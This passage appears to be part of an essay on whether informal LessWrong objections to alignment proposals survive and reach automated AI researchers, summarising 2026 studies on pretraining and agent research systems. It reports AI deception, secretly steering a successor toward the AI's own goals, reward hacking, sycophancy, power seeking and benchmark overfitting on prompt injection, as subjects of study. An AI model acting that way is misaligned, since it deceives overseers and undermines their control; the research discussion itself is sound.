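| *lesswrong 260509* | 906,338 comments from LessWrong | It leaves out shortform |

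GreaterWrong's mirror of Arbital was a real backup, because it held its own copy of the pages and people linked to it for years while the original was failing. It lacked the probability claims and the option to choose between rival versions of a page. A page about Arbital's plans for discussion on a second, static mirror has stray formatting codes in the text but is still readable. GreaterWrong's version of LessWrong offers much less protection, since it would have nothing new to show if LessWrong's servers went down.

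The Internet Archive is independent of the forums, but it had trouble with this software from the beginning. In 2018 a user of the new EA Forum reported that an archived post appeared briefly before a page-not-found message replaced it. The archived page was probably still trying to fetch its text from the live site. Even a working snapshot shows a thread only as it stood on one day, so it misses later replies and anything already deleted.

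None of these copies preserves the comments in full. The May 2026 dataset comes closest, and it probably includes all of Armstrong and Turner's argument. But it omits notes like the one by Griffin that Bowkis and colleagues cite, and any threads that authors removed without a trace. It can keep a comment's link to a shared document but not the document itself. The dataset's compiler has no formal connection to the forum and no obligation to produce another edition.

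The dataset's comments are easy to store. Even at a generous 200 words each, they total about 180 million words, or roughly a gigabyte of plain text, which fits on any memory stick. A researcher in 2046 will probably be able to find the text of most of these objections somewhere. Following a citation to them will be harder, because the original link won't lead to a copy on someone's disk. Authors who cite a comment can avoid most of this trouble by quoting it and saving the thread the same day.

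## Do automated researchers see these objections?

The threads will probably survive in some form, but their next reader may be an automated researcher, an AI agent or team of agents that reads earlier work, proposes methods, runs experiments and reports results. It can learn of an objection in two ways. If the thread was in the pretraining data, the large body of text on which the agent's language model was first trained, the model may recall the argument. The agent may also look the thread up while it works, which researchers call retrieval.

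A model can't recall anything written after its training data was collected, so one trained in early 2026 can't remember the October 2026 proof about fragile arguments. Recall is also less reliable than retrieval. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) notes that early chat models often invented citations when they answered from memory. It also reports an audit that found no invented citations among the 1,814 references in 49 papers by a 2026 system that checks its references. But retrieval finds a comment only if the agent thinks to search, uses the right words and looks somewhere that includes the comment.

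### Forum text in training data

LessWrong is public, so its pages can end up in the web crawls that developers use to build training sets. It is harder to find out how much of the site remains after they clean the data. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) give partial evidence in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models on DCLM, a public collection of web text, and wrote a filter to remove documents about AI. To check the filter, they labeled 529 documents, mainly DCLM pages with science-fiction terms, articles from LessWrong and items from a dataset of AI safety writing. They counted keywords rather than websites, so their statistics don't show how much of DCLM came from LessWrong.

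The LessWrong articles came from a ready-made dataset, LessWrong-43k. If the name refers to the number of entries, the dataset probably contains posts but not comments, since the site has about that many posts and far more comments. A developer who wants forum text can easily add the posts but may miss many of the objections.

Even if a model were trained on every LessWrong comment, the comments would be a very small part of its training data. At the earlier, generous estimate of 180 million words, they are about 240 million tokens, the word fragments that models process. Tice and colleagues pretrained on 500 billion tokens, so the comments would make up about 0.05% of the total. An objection that dozens of later posts refer to, such as obfuscated arguments, is more likely to affect the model than the delaying device that one commenter described under Turner's post.

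### What reading about misaligned AI does to a model

Developers also have a reason to keep such text out of training data. Tice and colleagues suspected that a model trained on many accounts of misbehaving AI learns to predict that AIs will misbehave, and then misbehaves when a prompt describes it as an AI.

They tested this with 4,174 questions. Each describes a situation and offers one aligned and one misaligned action. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the AI's own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from blog posts, essays, podcast transcripts and a forecast called *AI 2027*, and the other 1,503 from a textbook.

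The researchers then compared four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. For two versions, they had other AI models write documents about the situations in the article questions, about 2,800 per question for each version. The AI in the documents always takes the misaligned action for one version and the aligned action for the other. The documents made up about 1% of the training text. None were written for the textbook questions, so those questions test whether the effect carries over to new situations.

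| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Removing discussion of AI helped, but adding good examples helped much more. Adding bad examples made a small difference on the article questions and none on the textbook questions.

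All four versions then went through the same further training, the kind developers use to make a model helpful and safe. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary version chose the misaligned action on 34% of the article questions, and the version with good examples did so on 9%. The version with bad examples was less misaligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for later training to correct. When they added the bad examples late in pretraining, however, the increase in misalignment lasted.

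The evidence that good examples help is therefore much stronger than the evidence that accounts of misaligned AI do lasting harm, which is mixed. All of this evidence comes from small models answering questions with two options. Training each version took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip, so the researchers couldn't repeat it to see how much the results vary by chance.

### Should developers filter out the forums?

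The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. It removed any document that contained certain terms, including "MIRI" and "Redwood Research" (both AI safety organizations) and "RLHF" (a common training method). It also removed documents that contained both a word such as "AI" or "robot" and a word such as "kills", "deceives" or "dangerous".

Most counterexamples describe an AI behaving badly, so this filter would remove most of the objections in earlier sections. Armstrong's first comment on subagents, for example, describes one that kills everyone. If a training set stores a thread as a single document, the filter would remove the whole thread because one reply mentions MIRI. Tice and colleagues made the filter broad on purpose, to be confident that it caught nearly everything, and they consider it unsuitable for training a commercial model. A more careful filter might keep technical arguments,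 but someone would have to decide which ones to keep.

Filtering lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 14 points on one set of questions and 18 on the other, but adding good examples worked better and didn't require removing anything. When the researchers did both, filtering brought only marginal gains, which mostly disappeared after the further training. They concluded that the gains didn't justify the complexity or the risk of losing useful data, though they still see a place for selectively filtering especially harmful material.

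They also suggest why filtering did less. A model that has read almost nothing about AI in high-stakes situations probably doesn't know how a deceptive AI might reason. The good examples, by contrast, often describe an AI that considers the harmful action and rejects it. The first model's ignorance may be acceptable in an assistant, but it would be a serious handicap in a researcher whose job is to think of ways a training method could go wrong.

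The experiment did not measure that handicap. On seven tests of general ability, the filtered model averaged 48% and the ordinary one 49%. The tests cover facts, arithmetic, reasoning and following instructions. None of them involves criticizing an alignment proposal, so a filtered model could score about as well as an ordinary one and still be a much worse critic.

The experiment also doesn't show how much of the effect came from technical writing, because the filter removed science fiction, news and ordinary machine learning text along with alignment research. Even if the data had included every LessWrong comment, they would have made up only about 0.5% of the roughly 46 billion tokens removed. The comments could still be harmful, because a small amount of text can matter if it comes late in training. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of their good examples from just 500 million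 tokens added at the end of pretraining.

A developer could compromise by leaving the forums out of the pretraining data and letting research agents look them up. The text would still be available, but an agent that has never come across the idea of evading a penalty through a helper may not think to search for it.

### How one team of agents reads the literature

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives the most detailed account here of what automated alignment researchers read. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each of ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). In each round, an agent read a shared survey of the literature and the other agents' results, searched the web, wrote a short paper proposing a method, and used the method to train a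 small model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the trained model. The agents continued for up to 48 hours or until they stopped improving.

Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had proposed ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison gave the agents an advantage, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

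Four other agents, which Chen and colleagues call librarians, prepared the survey before the work began. One covered general methods of safety training, one covered methods for the particular failure, one covered why the failure arises and how people measure it, and one covered recent related work. They wrote a structured entry for each method, with a summary, the main insight, when the method would or would not help, the training objective and a recipe for reproducing it. The five researchers could add entries later.

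This format suits methods better than objections. A librarian can record a criticism of a method under the conditions in which the method would not help, and the third librarian's subject included the pitfalls of common measurements. But a counterexample that applies to a whole family of methods has no entry of its own. The template for the short papers also has no section for known objections, although each paper had to explain why its method should work and cite at least five earlier works.

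One of the human proposals shows what an agent can gain from a recorded objection. Its author wanted to reduce deception and considered preference optimization, which trains a model to favor one answer over another. The author chose a different training objective, citing a study in which preference optimization had backfired and cut a model's refusal rate for harmful requests from 74.4% to 33.4%. That warning was in a paper, so a librarian could also have found it.

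Informal work did get into the project. Chen and colleagues took one of their tests for reward hacking (gaming the measure of success) from a 2024 Alignment Forum post, which described an experiment they could turn into a test. A one-paragraph counterexample usually contains nothing a program can run, so it is much less likely to enter a system like this one.

### What happened when the researchers removed the survey

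Chen and colleagues also repeated their work on sycophancy with parts of the system missing. For each benchmark, or standard test, they measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score a method had closed:

(trained score − untrained score) / (1 − untrained score)

The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that fails to improve just one benchmark scores zero. The table gives the best score among the first 150 methods in each run. The "findings forum" is the agents' message board for sharing results.

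| Findings forum | Literature survey | Internet during the run | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 23.3% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 17.1% |
| Yes | Yes, prepared in advance | No | 29.4% |
| Yes | No | No | 20.7% |

The effect of the survey is the difference between the last two rows, 8.7 points. Removing the findings forum lowered the score by 6.2 points. Removing internet access did not detectably lower the score, and the run without it scored 6.1 points higher than the complete system.

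Each row is a single run, and Chen and colleagues report that repeated runs of the same setup differed by more than the gaps in the table. If the 6.1-point gain from cutting off the internet is probably chance, the 6.2-point loss from removing the forum could be too. The survey result is a little stronger and agrees with common sense, but it is still only suggestive.

The librarians had already searched the web to prepare the survey, so the internet result suggests only that the researchers didn't need to search it again on this task, not that agents can do without it. If the librarians had missed an important objection, agents without internet access could have known about it only from training or by discovering it themselves.

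### Agents follow the dominant literature

The agents proposed 1,601 methods, but most of the methods for each failure were alike. For sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on a well-known 2023 paper. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimization. Chen and colleagues attribute this similarity to the dominant literature on each failure. On two failures, however, the agents switched techniques when another one scored better.

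Convergence did little visible harm on these tasks. Scores kept rising while the variety of ideas stayed flat or fell slightly. In two extra runs, the researchers made the agents discard any idea an AI judge considered not novel enough. The winning methods became more novel and scored as well or better on the benchmarks. In a separate test using open-ended conversations, the new method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. Starting agents from a human researcher's idea made no clear difference across 30 runs of each kind.

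An agent working on benchmarks can encounter the problem an objection describes without having read the objection. Chen and colleagues had agents optimize a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others that the agents had not seen, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, the negative figure meaning that the model got worse. Anyone who knows Goodhart's law would have predicted something like this, but the researchers didn't need to know it because the extra tests exposed the problem.

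Many of the objections in the informal record can't be found by comparing scores. Chen and colleagues name eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of the diamond in the vault, as a task that is hard to supervise, unlike the ones in their study. An agent that compared the training scores of the honest reporter and the human simulator would find no difference, however many rounds it ran, so it would have to read the objection or think of it.

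### Tools that check only papers

Other AI tools check whether a paper's ideas are new, or review the whole paper. Their designers mostly keep informal sources out.

*ScholarPeer* (Goyal, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of agents that reviews machine learning papers. To avoid low-quality sources, the system searches only leading conferences and arXiv. One agent generates skeptical questions about whether the paper under review is technically sound, and another answers them from the paper itself. Only the agent that answers questions about novelty and significance can search the literature. An objection made on a forum can't enter the review by either route unless a paper repeats it.

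*MemoNoveltyAgent* (2026) criticizes general web research tools as "easily distracted by non-academic content like blogs". Its own system compares a paper with the works it cites and the works that those cite. The system also draws on more than 8,000 papers accepted by ICLR, a large machine learning conference that publishes its reviews, and it does store the reviewers' comments where these are available. It leaves out rejected papers, so it misses the reviews whose objections were strong enough to prevent acceptance.

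*OpenNovelty* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that checks a paper's claims of novelty using a single academic search engine. The tool phrases each query in several ways, which helps when two authors use different words for the same idea, and it ignores citation counts and the prestige of the venue. In one example, it narrowed 2,328 search results to 73 papers and compared the new paper with those. If none of them undermines a claim of novelty, the tool reports that it cannot refute the claim. Zhang and colleagues warn that this means only that the tool found no refuting paper in its index, but a busy reviewer may still take it to mean that the idea is new.

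*Distribird* (Süli, Eigner and Hollós, 2026), which collects published measurements to help scientists choose starting assumptions for their models, has a stricter rule. To guard against invented references, its optional web agents check whatever they find against Semantic Scholar, an academic index, before including it. An alignment tool with the same rule would exclude a real comment that isn't in the index, just as it would exclude an invented paper.

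| System | What it is for | Where it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues | Reviewing papers | Leading conferences and arXiv |
| *MemoNoveltyAgent* | Checking novelty | Two layers of references, and accepted ICLR papers with reviews |
| Zhang and colleagues | Checking novelty | One academic search engine |
| Süli and colleagues | Collecting published measurements | Two academic indexes, plus optional web searches checked against one of them |

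These restrictions are reasonable for most papers, since the web is full of errors and citing an anonymous comment as prior work would annoy authors and reviewers. But they work badly in a field where researchers publish important objections as comments. Suppose someone submits a paper with a new impact penalty similar to Turner's. The tool would probably find *Conservative Agency*, whose abstract doesn't mention subagents, but not Armstrong's posts. It could correctly report how the new penalty differs from the old one and still miss that the same objection defeats both.

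Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that when agents call a result new, they mean only that they didn't find it in the literature they could reach. Their concern is paywalled papers, which agents can find in an index but can't read. Anyone can read forum comments, but the tools don't search them.

In 2026, LessWrong introduced an interface that gives AI agents access to comments as well as posts. In the instructions, LessWrong asks agents to consider what a critical reader would say they had missed. The comments under an alignment proposal may answer that question. But the interface helps only agents whose designers let them use it, which excludes tools restricted to conferences and arXiv.

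### Why more agents may not help

Bowkis and colleagues explain why even a large group of agents might never notice a serious objection. They are concerned with what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear test of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Deciding whether an informal counterexample defeats a proposal is often such a task, as the long disagreement between Turner and Armstrong suggests.

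If people train agents by rewarding research that looks right to them, the remaining errors will tend to be ones people don't notice. Agents that share weights, training data and training methods will also tend to make the same errors, so a second copy may approve what the first got wrong. Bowkis and colleagues support this with reasoning and examples from the history of science rather than an experiment on alignment research.

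Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a measurement from another study, in which a panel of nine AI judges could be worth only about two independent votes. A standard formula gives an idea of how much overlap that implies. If the errors of any two judges have correlation r, a panel of n judges is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1) · r)

independent ones. For nine judges to be worth two, r must be about 0.44. Suppose each judge has an even chance of missing a particular objection. Nine independent judges would all miss it once in 512 cases, but two would both miss it once in four.

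Chen and colleagues' system has this kind of overlap. All four librarians ran on one model, all five researchers ran on another, and the researchers shared a single survey. Filtering could make the overlap worse, because every model trained on the same filtered text would lack the same objections. Using models from different developers helps, but Gusev and Bernal Neira, who partly did this in their own experiment, say it reduces the correlation without removing it.

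Old comments are useful here because people wrote them without help from today's models, so an objection from 2018 can't reflect a blind spot that comes from how a company trained its agents in 2026. But the commenters had their own blind spots, and a model that learned about alignment from their threads may have picked up the shared assumptions that helped keep Shah away.

### Can models find the objections themselves?

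The archive would matter less if models could work out the objections without it. They often can when a computer can check the answer. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a September 2026 result in which about ten thousand OpenAI agents took 88 hours to prove that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under a smooth outside force, a counterexample to the idea that such flows always stay smooth. Checking the proof by computer took another 17 hours. Such agents could probably also have found the theoretical half of the obfuscated arguments problem.

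Agents can also find faults in each other's work. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of agents a research topic, some papers and computing tools, and told them to make progress. One group built a program to calculate limits on the best possible answers to optimization problems. The program produced a certificate for each limit, which a second program could check. The agents first reported certified limits for 269 of 289 test problems. An agent later audited the work and found that the checking program had accepted steps without enforcing the conditions that made them valid. Only 188 of the original results passed a recheck, and a new run certified 203. None of the limits turned out to be false, but many had been justified incorrectly. The agent found the fault without a person pointing it out, and its finding is much like an objection that exposes an unstated assumption.

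It is harder to know what the agents missed. Gusev and Bernal Neira say that agents found every error they know of before any person looked at the work. But the two of them have read only part of the output, and no independent group of people reviewed the same material for comparison.

Goyal and colleagues tested how well AI systems criticize written arguments, using 1,786 submissions to ICLR. Their system combines several agents with a literature search. An AI judge compared its reviews with those of a single agent that used the same model and had a search tool. On assessing a paper's significance, their system won 71.9% of the comparisons and lost 14.8%. On technical accuracy it won 37.2% and lost 36.0%, and the rest were ties. The extra agents and the literature search made the reviews much better at placing a paper in its field, but hardly any better at getting the technical points right.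 Because the judge was also a language model, it may have missed some of the same flaws as the reviewers.

Testing models on the objections in this record is difficult because a model that describes the subagent problem today may be repeating it from its training data. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research that people completed after a model's training data ends, so that the testers have the answer but the training data doesn't contain it. The mistake in the June 2025 version of the prover-estimator paper would be a good case. Testers could give that version to a model that has no web access and was trained before the correction became public, and see whether it finds the mistake. They could also give it the corrected version, to see how often it reports a mistake that isn't there.

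Barnes's objection to the same paper, that its protocol doesn't solve the examples in the 2020 post, would make a harder test. Testers could give a model the paper and the post, but not her comment, and ask whether the paper solves the problem in the post. An expert would then have to decide whether the model had made her objection, a different good one, or one that only sounds convincing.
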